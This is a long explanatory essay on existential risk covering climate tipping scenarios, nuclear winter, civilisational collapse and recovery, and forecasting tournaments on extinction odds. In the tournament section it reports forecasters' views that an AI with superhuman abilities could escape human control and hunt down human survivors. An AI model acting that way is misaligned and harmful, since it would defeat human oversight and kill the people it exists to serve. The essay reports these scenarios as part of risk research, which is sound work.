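Climate Action Tracker estimates that heat killed more than 50,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2026. It is hard to see how humid heat could cause extinction, though, because it would have to reach everywhere, including Siberia, Patagonia and high mountains, and last so long that air conditioning, cellars and migration could no longer keep people alive. A world 12°C warmer might support only a small part of today's population, but parts of that world would still be habitable.

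### Could the Earth become like Venus?

Stephen Hawking feared something worse. In 2017 he warned that the Earth could end up like Venus, with a temperature of 250°C and sulphuric acid falling as rain. (Venus is in fact hotter still, at about 460°C.)

A *runaway greenhouse*, in which a planet heats until its oceans boil away, is physically possible. A warmer planet normally sheds more heat, which stabilises its temperature. But warming also puts more water vapour into the air, and water vapour traps heat. When the air is hot and moist enough, heat can escape to space only from high in the atmosphere, and the outflow reaches a maximum no matter how hot the ground gets. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that maximum, it keeps heating.

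In 2013, Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated that a hot, moist atmosphere can radiate at most 282 watts per square metre to space. The Earth now absorbs about 240, roughly 40 below that limit. But they also found that an atmosphere full of steam would absorb 294, more than it could radiate, so if the Earth ever got into that state, it might stay there. The Earth avoids this because much of its air is dry, which lets heat escape, and because its clouds reflect more heat than they trap. Goldblatt and his colleagues concluded that human emissions are probably too small to trigger the change.

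Other evidence also suggests that a runaway greenhouse effect is unlikely. Jérémy Leconte and colleagues used a three-dimensional model, which can represent the dry regions, and found that sunlight would have to be about 10% stronger to start one. The Sun will take around a billion years to brighten that much. About 50 million years ago, Earth had more than 1,000 ppm of CO₂ and was at least 10°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, yet it kept its oceans and mammals flourished.

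A less extreme warming is harder to rule out. In 2016 Max Popp and colleagues simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean, and its surface temperature jumped above 57°C when CO₂ reached 1,520 ppm. That heat would kill nearly everyone, though the oceans would not boil. The simulation left out Earth's continents, ice and ocean currents, and the warm period 50 million years ago may have had nearly as much CO₂ with no such jump. At today's rate of increase, CO₂ would take more than 400 years to reach 1,520 ppm.

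Only this part of the subject resembles the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air, because physicists can compare energy gained with energy lost and show that the disaster is very unlikely. The safety argument is weaker than the one for the bomb because the behavior of clouds is harder to calculate than that of nitrogen, but several independent lines of evidence support it. David Gross's view that climate change can't kill all of humanity by itself fits this evidence well.

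### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that warming could do most of its damage through famine, extreme weather, war and disease acting together, and that scientists have hardly studied these combinations. They cite counts of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports, which show that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its likelihood justifies. As an example of what such research might look for, they note that about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Under high emissions and high population growth, that could rise to 2 billion by 2070, in an area that includes two nuclear powers.

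They want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, and they want research into how societies break down under stress. They do not estimate how likely any of it is.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that the worst cases already get too much attention. Thousands of studies use a scenario in which coal use grows several times over and the planet warms by 4 to 5°C this century. Actual emissions are well below that scenario's, and the three thought that presenting it as the expected future misleads governments and adds to despair.

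Kemp and colleagues replied that studying high emissions is different from studying catastrophe. Researchers can use a very hot scenario to study rainfall without asking whether states would survive it, and moderate emissions could cause severe warming if the climate is sensitive to them.

Both sides are largely right, because they are counting different studies. Climate modellers have simulated extreme heat many times. Far fewer researchers have studied how it could lead to harvests failing in several countries at once, export bans, refugees and war, which would cause most of the deaths. Burgess and his colleagues are more convincing on emissions. Their case is weaker on the consequences of warming, because 3°C is now close to the central forecast and nobody has a good estimate of how many people it would kill.

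### Why climate scientists give no odds of extinction

Climate scientists regularly publish probabilities for climate sensitivity, sea level and how often heatwaves recur. They have good reasons for almost never publishing one for human extinction.

Climate models can calculate the temperature in Lagos in 2090, but they don't include the governments, armies or grain markets that would affect how people fare as the climate warms. The IPCC allows its authors to use terms such as "likely" only where they have evidence to support them, and no one has described a complete path from warming to human extinction. The IPCC also treats emissions as a choice and assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so any risk it reports depends on how much people decide to emit.

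Professional caution may also help explain the lack of published odds. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Naomi Oreskes, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Brysse and colleagues suggested that accusations of alarmism and a scientific culture that values restraint had led researchers to underestimate some changes. If so, the lack of published odds is poor evidence that the odds are negligible.

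The existing estimates come mostly from philosophers and forecasters. Ord, for example, puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, but judges the direct risk of extinction to be very low. Climate science can neither confirm nor refute his figure, because it depends mostly on what hungry and frightened societies would do to one another and whether the survivors could rebuild.

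## From mass death to collapse or extinction

In the worst war that Xia and colleagues modelled, more than 5 billion people would have no food after two years, while about a billion would still have enough. Whether that war was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the survivors rebuilt an industrial civilisation, stayed poor for good or died out too. Evidence on which outcome is most likely comes from past disasters, models of the world economy and studies of how much food survivors could grow.

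### Plagues, fallen states and recoveries

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans from 1347 to 1351, but European civilisation did not collapse. Kingdoms, courts and universities kept going, and England and France soon returned to fighting the Hundred Years' War. Wages rose because there were fewer workers for the same amount of land. Europe took roughly two centuries to regain its earlier population.

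The Americas are a grimmer precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population after Europeans arrived. Conquest and forced labour came with the diseases. The Aztec and Inca empires fell and were never restored, though many indigenous peoples survived.

Some societies have collapsed and then recovered with help from neighbours. Around 1200 BC the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, and the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. After the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands. Western Europe later regained much of Greek science from Byzantium and the Islamic world. A worldwide collapse would leave survivors with no intact neighbours to learn from.

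The closest historical parallel to a nuclear winter may be the cold period that began in 536, when volcanic eruptions dimmed the sun. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places would best withstand a global catastrophe, reports that societies with broad political participation and decentralised decisions tended to cope better with that cold. But few such cases exist to compare, and European summers cooled by only about 2°C, while a war that put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere would cool the whole Earth by more than 8°C.

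The Black Death also did not damage fields or ploughs or dim the sunlight, so each survivor had more to live on. A nuclear winter would shrink the harvest along with the population. Most medieval Europeans grew food for a living, whereas today more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, and the farms that feed them depend on diesel and factory-made fertiliser. Modern survivors would have some advantages, such as better seeds, an understanding of germs, and libraries in thousands of towns. History is good evidence that losing half the population does not by itself end a civilisation, but much weaker evidence about the effects of losing trade and industry everywhere at once.

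### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

A civilisation could also decline without a war or a plague. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a book based on a computer model called World3. The model treats the world as a single country and follows its population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

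Two feedback loops drive growth in World3: more people have more children, and more factories produce more machinery for building factories. Other loops hold growth back. As the best ores run out, mining takes up more of the available machinery and leaves less for replacing worn-out factories and farm equipment. Pollution lowers harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay. The economy can therefore grow past what the planet can support before anyone feels the damage, which the modellers called *overshoot*.

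In the "standard run", which continued the trends of the time, industrial output peaks early in the 21st century. Population peaks around 2030 and then falls by about half a billion people per decade. Doubling the resources only delays the collapse, and pollution then causes it. The book gives a formula that explains why extra resources help so little. If a stock would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *g*, the stock lasts

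ln(1 + *g* × *s*) / *g* years

At 4% growth, a 250-year stock is gone in 60 years, and a 500-year stock in 76.

In a 2020 study, Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, compared four World3 scenarios with real-world data. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, in which civilisation collapses, and one in which rapid technological progress limits the damage to a moderate decline. These two scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so the good fit is no evidence that a collapse is coming. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match recent data. The peaks came out higher and a few years later, but the model still projected a collapse.

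Economists attacked the approach from the start. William Nordhaus called the model's forerunner "measurement without data", and Robert Solow objected that World3 had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less, recycle more and look for substitutes. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals Ehrlich chose would get cheaper over ten years, after inflation, and all five did. By the same formula, the 250-year stock would never run out if technology made its use shrink by just 0.4% a year instead of growing.

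The objection is strong for metals but weaker for pollution, because for most of industrial history nobody paid to emit carbon dioxide. Either way, World3 provides little evidence about extinction. It leaves out war, and its equations describe a working industrial economy, so they are least trustworthy after the collapse begins. Even if the population fell by half a billion per decade from 2030 to 2100, nearly 5 billion people would remain. That decline is about 3% every five years, too slow to meet the forecasters' definition of a global catastrophe, which is 10% in five years.

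### How the actuaries got a 50% loss

A more recent warning of economic ruin comes from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body for people who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), its report with scientists at the University of Exeter, calls the planet insolvent if it can no longer supply enough food, water and other essentials to support society. The report made news by claiming that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090.

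That figure comes from an IFoA report of 2023, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, and the method is simple:

1. Pick a level of warming at which the economy ceases to exist, such as 4, 5 or 6°C.
2. Draw an S-shaped curve that reaches a 100% loss at about that temperature. At 3°C of warming, the loss is about 30% if ruin comes at 6°C, and 80% if it comes at 4°C.
3. Assume that the planet warms by about 1°C every 30 years, which brings it to 3°C by 2080.
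4. Find the date at which the loss passes 50%.

The result depends almost entirely on the temperature chosen in the first step. No data on harvests, trade or deaths go into it. Insurers use this technique, called a *reverse stress test*, to start from bankruptcy and work backwards to what could cause it. It is useful for finding dangers to prepare for, but it can't predict when they will arrive. Yet the lead author, Sandy Trust, said the method "shows a 50% GDP contraction between 2070 and 2090" unless the world changes course.

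The criticism of mainstream estimates is more persuasive. One widely used estimate is that 3°C of warming would cost only 2% of world output. Trust and colleagues object that it omits many of the worst risks, including tipping points, and assumes that climate change will barely affect 87% of the economy. They cite other estimates as high as 63%. But they also relied on a forecast of a 19% loss by 2050 from a Potsdam Institute (PIK) study, which its authors retracted in December 2025 after two published critiques. The PIK researchers plan to submit a new version, according to the institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

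Journalists also misread *Planetary Solvency* as forecasting billions of deaths. A table in the report sorts possible outcomes by severity, and its "extreme" row contains both warming of 3°C or more by 2050 and more than 4 billion deaths. Climate & Capital Media's *Global GDP could fall by 50% from climate risk shocks* reported that this warming would probably cause those deaths. The IFoA clarifies on the report's web page that the two entries are separate labels and that it made no such forecast. Trust and colleagues did not project deaths at all, because they found too little research to support a projection.

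Halving an economy would also not necessarily end a civilisation. Ukraine's recorded output fell by about 60% in the 1990s and the state survived, although it could still trade with a world that was doing better. A worldwide loss of that size would be far more dangerous, but it would not on its own imply extinction or a permanent collapse.

### Feeding an island in the dark

The strongest argument that people would survive a nuclear winter concerns islands in the Southern Hemisphere. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, calculated the smallest area of frost-resistant crops that could feed everyone in New Zealand if all trade stopped. Each person needed 81 grams of protein and about 2,080 kilocalories a day. The most efficient mix was wheat and carrots.

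They then compared those needs with what farmers grow now. Present harvests of frost-resistant crops would cover only 74% of the country's needs, a shortfall of 26%, even if there were no nuclear winter. In the 150 Tg case, yields fall by 61%, so farmers would harvest 39% of the usual amount:

0.74 × 0.39 ≈ 0.29

That leaves a shortfall of 71%. But these figures reflect what New Zealand's farmers choose to plant, and the land could produce much more. In a normal climate, about 117,000 hectares of wheat would feed the whole country. At 39% of the normal yield, it would take 300,000 hectares, the area of a square about 55 kilometres on each side.

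New Zealand also exports 3.9 times as much food energy as its people eat. A 61% cut would still leave about one and a half times what they need. But most of those exports are dairy products, and Wilson and colleagues point out that dairy farming depends on imported diesel and fertiliser, daily milk collections and large factories. So New Zealanders might go hungry because the farms and factories stopped working, even if the climate still let them grow enough.

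Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, examined the fuel problem for Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of 91,800 people. Gardens and parks could feed a fifth of them. In a normal climate, 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside the city could feed the rest. Farming those potatoes would take about 135,000 litres of biodiesel a year, at 118 litres per hectare. A hectare of canola yields 1,228 litres, so another 110 hectares would supply the fuel. A nuclear winter would require considerably more land, and people would need seeds, fertiliser and a refinery ready in time. Most families in Palmerston North live in houses with gardens, so the result doesn't apply to Mumbai or Lagos.

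### Food that needs little sunlight

Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters have studied how to feed survivors of a nuclear war. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) planned diets of 2,100 kilocalories a day for a world with 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. People would first eat stored grain and the animals they could no longer feed, then mostly potatoes. Seaweed and sugar made from plant fibre could be available in large amounts after about six months. Greenhouse crops would take six months to a year, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane would take about a year.

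These diets would meet most nutritional needs, although some would be short of vitamins D, E and K. But food stocks would run out after three to six months, just as the first new foods were becoming available. Pham and colleagues assume that governments have prepared and respond effectively, and that enough industry still works to build greenhouses and bioreactors. The study shows that a full-scale nuclear winter need not starve most of humanity, but governments might not manage the response, and few have prepared for it.

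Jehn and colleagues drew on 152 documents about nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats, and found no place that could withstand them all. Isolation, for example, helps an island keep out a disease but hurts it when fuel shipments stop. Australia did best across the widest range of threats, but even Australia would need continued trade. They based this result partly on how often countries came up in the literature, so they present it as illustrative, not as a ranking.

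### If 99% die

If a catastrophe killed 99% of today's roughly 8 billion people, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world's population in the first millennium BC. They would have to multiply a hundredfold to get back to 8 billion.

| Growth per year | Years to return to 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 2%, as in the late 1960s | 233 |
| 1% | 463 |
| 0.1%, closer to the rate before industry | 4,600 |

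Eighty million is also far more than the *minimum viable population*, the smallest population likely to survive over the long run. By a rule of thumb in conservation biology, a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding and 500 to keep its genetic diversity over the long run. The total has to be larger because not everyone has children, and some biologists recommend several thousand. But genetic studies suggest that the Polynesians who settled New Zealand founded a lasting population with only about 70 to 200 women.

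Some surveys count humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remain. For 80 million survivors to fall below that number, more than 99.99% of them would have to die. If they lived in 80,000 communities of 1,000 people, and each community independently had a 99% chance of failing, about 800 communities would still survive. Extinction would therefore require something that reached nearly all of them, which is why a RAND study of AI and extinction emphasizes how numerous and widely scattered humans are.

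The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each community's survival is independent of the others'. Soot would dim the sunlight over every community's fields at once, and survivors could carry an engineered disease from one refuge to the next.

### Why survivors might not rebuild

Catastrophes can come in clusters. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a world already stressed by vast volcanic eruptions, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such combinations made some past mass extinctions worse. Modern cities would become unlivable soon after power and food deliveries stopped. Survivors of a nuclear winter would also face global warming again once the soot cleared, because most of the carbon dioxide would still be in the air.

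Countries might also fight again after the first war. The National Academies assumed that they would use only about half their nuclear weapons in a war, which could leave the other half for another one. Studies of crop yields leave out the danger from hungry states that still have working missiles.

Surviving books would not be enough to preserve technical knowledge. Making a computer chip or a modern antibiotic takes thousands of specialists, whose suppliers depend on other specialists, and much of what they know has never been written down. Eighty million scattered people could probably keep up farming, metalworking and basic medicine, but they would lose much of the rest within a generation unless they had power and spare parts to practise with.

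A shortage of fuel may be the most serious physical obstacle to rebuilding industry. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal and oil. Reaching what is left often takes machinery that only an industrial society can build. The loss of rich ores matters less, because ruined cities would hold enormous amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. Charcoal can replace coal in ironmaking, as it still does in parts of Brazil, although the supply of wood limits how much iron can be made this way.

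None of these obstacles clearly makes recovery impossible, and a slow recovery is not a permanent collapse. A long setback would add little risk of natural extinction. Judging by how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the annual chance of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000, or about 1% over 10,000 years. Seth Baum cautions that this figure ignores how natural hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. The greater worry is that nobody has seen a society industrialise a second time without easy fuel or outside help, so anyone who estimates the chance of permanent collapse is mostly guessing whether one could.

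### Extinction, cause by cause

The review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins is a useful guide to researchers' views. Most of the dangers it covers could kill huge numbers of people, but few have a clear path to human extinction.

| Cause | Position on human extinction |
|---|---|
| Asteroid | About a 1 in 120,000 chance this century of an impact by one over 1 km wide; extinction would probably take a much larger one |
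| Volcanic eruption | Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could do it |
| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely as the main cause; no credible path described |
| Engineered disease | "Extremely low" in one study, 1 in 30 this century according to Toby Ord |
| Nuclear war | Unlikely to do it directly |
| Climate change | Direct risk appears very low, but the worst cases need more study |
| Other environmental damage | A direct link appears implausible |
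| Advanced AI | Loss of control over AI with superhuman abilities is the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction; many research leaders think it highly unlikely |

The disagreement over engineered disease shows how little these judgements rest on data. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and climate change are too high. According to the review, extinction by disease is most plausible in combination with other disasters.

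If environmental damage is unlikely to kill everyone, its main contribution to existential risk is probably indirect. Drought and failed harvests can bring nuclear states closer to war, and poor soils and an unstable climate would make it harder to recover from one. The earlier illustration of a century's risk from nuclear war multiplied a 63% chance of war by a one-in-three chance of mass death and a one-in-fifty chance of no recovery, which gave about 0.4%. Suppose that environmental damage raised the chance of war to 70% and doubled the chance of no recovery:

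0.70 × 1/3 × 1/25 ≈ 0.9%

The existential risk has more than doubled, although the environmental damage itself has killed no one. The increase is about five times Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Many researchers therefore treat environmental damage mainly as a risk factor.

The inputs here are invented, however, and no one has measured the real ones. Warming could even make some wars less likely, for instance by leaving a rival too weak to fight. Researchers have good reason to think that environmental damage raises the risk from other causes, but they can't yet say whether it increases that risk by 10% or doubles it.

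## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers have no record of how often a nuclear war ends in permanent collapse, or of how much environmental damage adds to the danger, so they have asked large groups of people for estimates. Asking a group has an advantage over relying on a single physicist like David Gross, because the spread of answers shows how much informed people disagree. Some researchers also run forecasting tournaments, in which participants explain their forecasts, debate them and earn money for accuracy.

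### Scoring a forecast before anyone knows the answer

A common way to score a forecast is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and over many questions forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

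This scoring method works for rain but not for extinction, because survival would reveal little about who was right. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 0.4%. If humanity survives, they score 0.0009 and 0.000016, both very close to the perfect score of 0. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the same two figures to argue that surviving to 2100 would hardly settle who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concluded that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

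One substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, in which each participant gives a forecast and also predicts the median (the middle answer) of the other participants' forecasts. The organisers can score this prediction as soon as everyone has answered. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% but predicts that the experts' median will be 5% scores well if it is, whatever the true risk.

The idea behind reciprocal scoring is that if everyone expects the others to study the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to study it too. Ezra Karger and others reported in 2021 that forecasts collected this way can be as accurate as forecasts scored against real outcomes. But the method also rewards people for knowing their colleagues. If a group shares a mistake, the members who predict it score well.

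### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, led by Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the largest attempt to apply these methods to existential risk. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The other 89 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics.

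In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the team spent about six months preparing definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The team settled on the 10% threshold for a catastrophe and the 5,000-survivor threshold for extinction.

The tournament had four stages:

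1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. They discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and participants made their final forecasts.

Participants could win money for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on short-term questions. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring.

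The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The experts in each row specialize in that risk.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
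| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For all causes together, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The median expert gave 20% and 6%.

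The organisers left engineered disease out of the main tournament because their funders worried that discussing it might spread dangerous ideas. In a separate survey afterwards, superforecasters estimated a 0.01% chance that engineered disease would cause extinction by 2100. Toby Ord's estimate of the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe, 1 in 30, is more than 300 times higher.

### Nuclear war or AI?

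Superforecasters thought nuclear war (4%) more likely than AI (2.1%) to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The experts' estimates were in the opposite order, but they came from separate panels. The 30 AI specialists put the risk from AI at 12%, and the 13 nuclear specialists put the risk from nuclear war at 8%. Each panel might worry most about its own subject. This doesn't seem to have affected the nuclear estimate, because 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8%.

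For extinction, both groups put AI first, and by about the same margin. The superforecasters' figure for AI is 5.1 times their figure for nuclear war, and the experts' is 5.5 times. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows why the order changes. Going by the superforecasters' medians, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with one AI catastrophe in six. For the experts it is one in 15 and one in four. (Medians of separate questions don't divide exactly, so these are rough.)

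The participants' reasons fit this pattern. Several teams noted that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. Sceptics about AI argued similarly that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill people in such places. Others answered that an AI might only have to succeed once, and Alexander suggested that people rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

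Even the experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe up to 2030. The nuclear forecasts imply a nearly constant risk, around 0.05% a year for superforecasters and 0.11% for experts. The AI forecasts start close to zero and rise steeply after 2030, so they depend heavily on when participants expected powerful AI.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do once it existed.

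Both groups also said how they would spend money to reduce existential risk. Both put the largest share of an extra $10,000 into AI, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one. When the superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, they gave the most to nuclear risk in the final survey. They apparently thought AI risk was smaller but more neglected.

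### Climate change in the tournament and in a separate study

Climate change was one of the four subjects in the organisers' call for participants. Their climate questions covered global temperature and the progress of clean technologies, and the two groups broadly agreed on how much the planet would warm. The summary of catastrophe and extinction forecasts has no entry for climate change, so it lacks the comparison with nuclear war and AI that would be most useful.

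Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) partly fills this gap. For it, 51 superforecasters answered 22 questions, and ten specialists commented on their first forecasts. The Forethought Foundation, a research group, commissioned the work alongside a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. The superforecasters expected nearly 30% of the Amazon to turn into savannah or grassland by 2100, but expected world crop yields to keep rising.

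They gave a combined probability of 1% for extinction by 2100. Nearly everyone's answer lay between 0 and 1%, and the median among those people was 0.00055%, about 1,800 times lower than the combined figure. One person answered 10%. A single high answer can greatly raise an average of tiny numbers: if 25 people say zero and one says 10%, the average is 0.4% and the median is zero. A reader who sees only the average or only the median gets a misleading picture of the group.

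The question was also unusually broad. Climate change counted as a cause if extinction would not have happened without it, so a nuclear war over failed harvests would qualify. One superforecaster worked through the possibilities by giving each cause of extinction a probability and then guessing in what share of cases climate change would be necessary:

| Cause of extinction | Probability by 2100 | Share that needs climate change | Product |
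|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown causes | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Total | | | 0.048% |

This treats climate change as a risk factor and arrives at about 1 in 2,000. The combined figure of 1% is hard to believe by comparison. It equals the superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament for extinction from all causes combined, so if both were right, humanity could hardly go extinct this century without climate change contributing.

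### Why months of debate changed few minds

Experts and superforecasters did not converge, although the organisers had hoped they would by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he couldn't get colleagues who suspected hype to look closely at recent progress. Another participant waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they came. People argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, which made it hard to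 learn why someone disagreed.

The organisers' less flattering explanation, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence covers only those participants, although the superforecasters changed their minds just as little.

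In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to test whether better conversations would reduce disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought that by the end they understood one another's arguments, but the two groups barely converged.

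They also searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best question they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about timing, as their long-term forecasts were similar. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a disaster such as extinction or the loss of half of humanity together with a large drop in wellbeing, and the worried group saw a 40% chance.

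People's general outlook also seems to affect their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Someone who thinks the world is fragile will expect trouble from many sources, and a single fact about AI or warheads is unlikely to change that.

### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

The panel of thirteen nuclear specialists was small. Two years later, the institute worked with the Open Nuclear Network, which tries to reduce nuclear risk, to survey many more. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. That death toll is about an eightieth of the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

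| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The experts' estimates varied widely. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more.

Those who saw a high risk pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who saw a low risk pointed to decades without nuclear use, and some thought that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities. The experts considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause but also gave substantial weight to conflicts between China and the United States, on the Korean Peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran.

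To find out what drove the forecasts, Williams and colleagues asked participants how likely various events were by 2030 and how much each would change their forecasts for 2045. In the table, "fighting" means more than 500 deaths in a year, and a multiplier of 2 means the event would double the forecast risk.

| Event before 2030 | Experts' probability | Experts' multiplier | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' multiplier |
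|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO state | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| A non-state group acquires them | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| A weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

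Such answers have to fit together. Take an expert who holds the median views on Taiwan. The risk is 5% overall and 2.3 times that, or 11.5%, if China invades, which has a 25% chance. The risk without an invasion then has to be

(5% − 0.25 × 11.5%) / 0.75 ≈ 2.8%

For this expert, more than half of the total risk comes from futures in which China invades Taiwan by 2030. Many participants got this kind of arithmetic wrong. A third gave at least one set of answers that contradicted itself or their written reasons, and Williams and colleagues excluded those answers.

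The multipliers reflect both the evidence an event would provide about the risk and the event's effect on the risk. A hypothetical accidental explosion left the median forecast unchanged because participants disagreed about what it would mean. Many would become more worried, but about 15% would become less worried because they thought an accident might frighten governments into taking precautions.

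### Six policies that might halve the risk

In a second round, participants judged six policies:

- All nuclear states join a secure communications network for crises.
- All of them carry out "failsafe reviews", which look for ways that a weapon could go off or a launch could happen by mistake.
- All of them ratify the treaty that bans nuclear tests.
- The five long-established nuclear powers, India and Pakistan sign a treaty to stop making material for weapons.
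- The US president loses the sole authority to order a nuclear attack.
- The five powers agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the riskiest uses.

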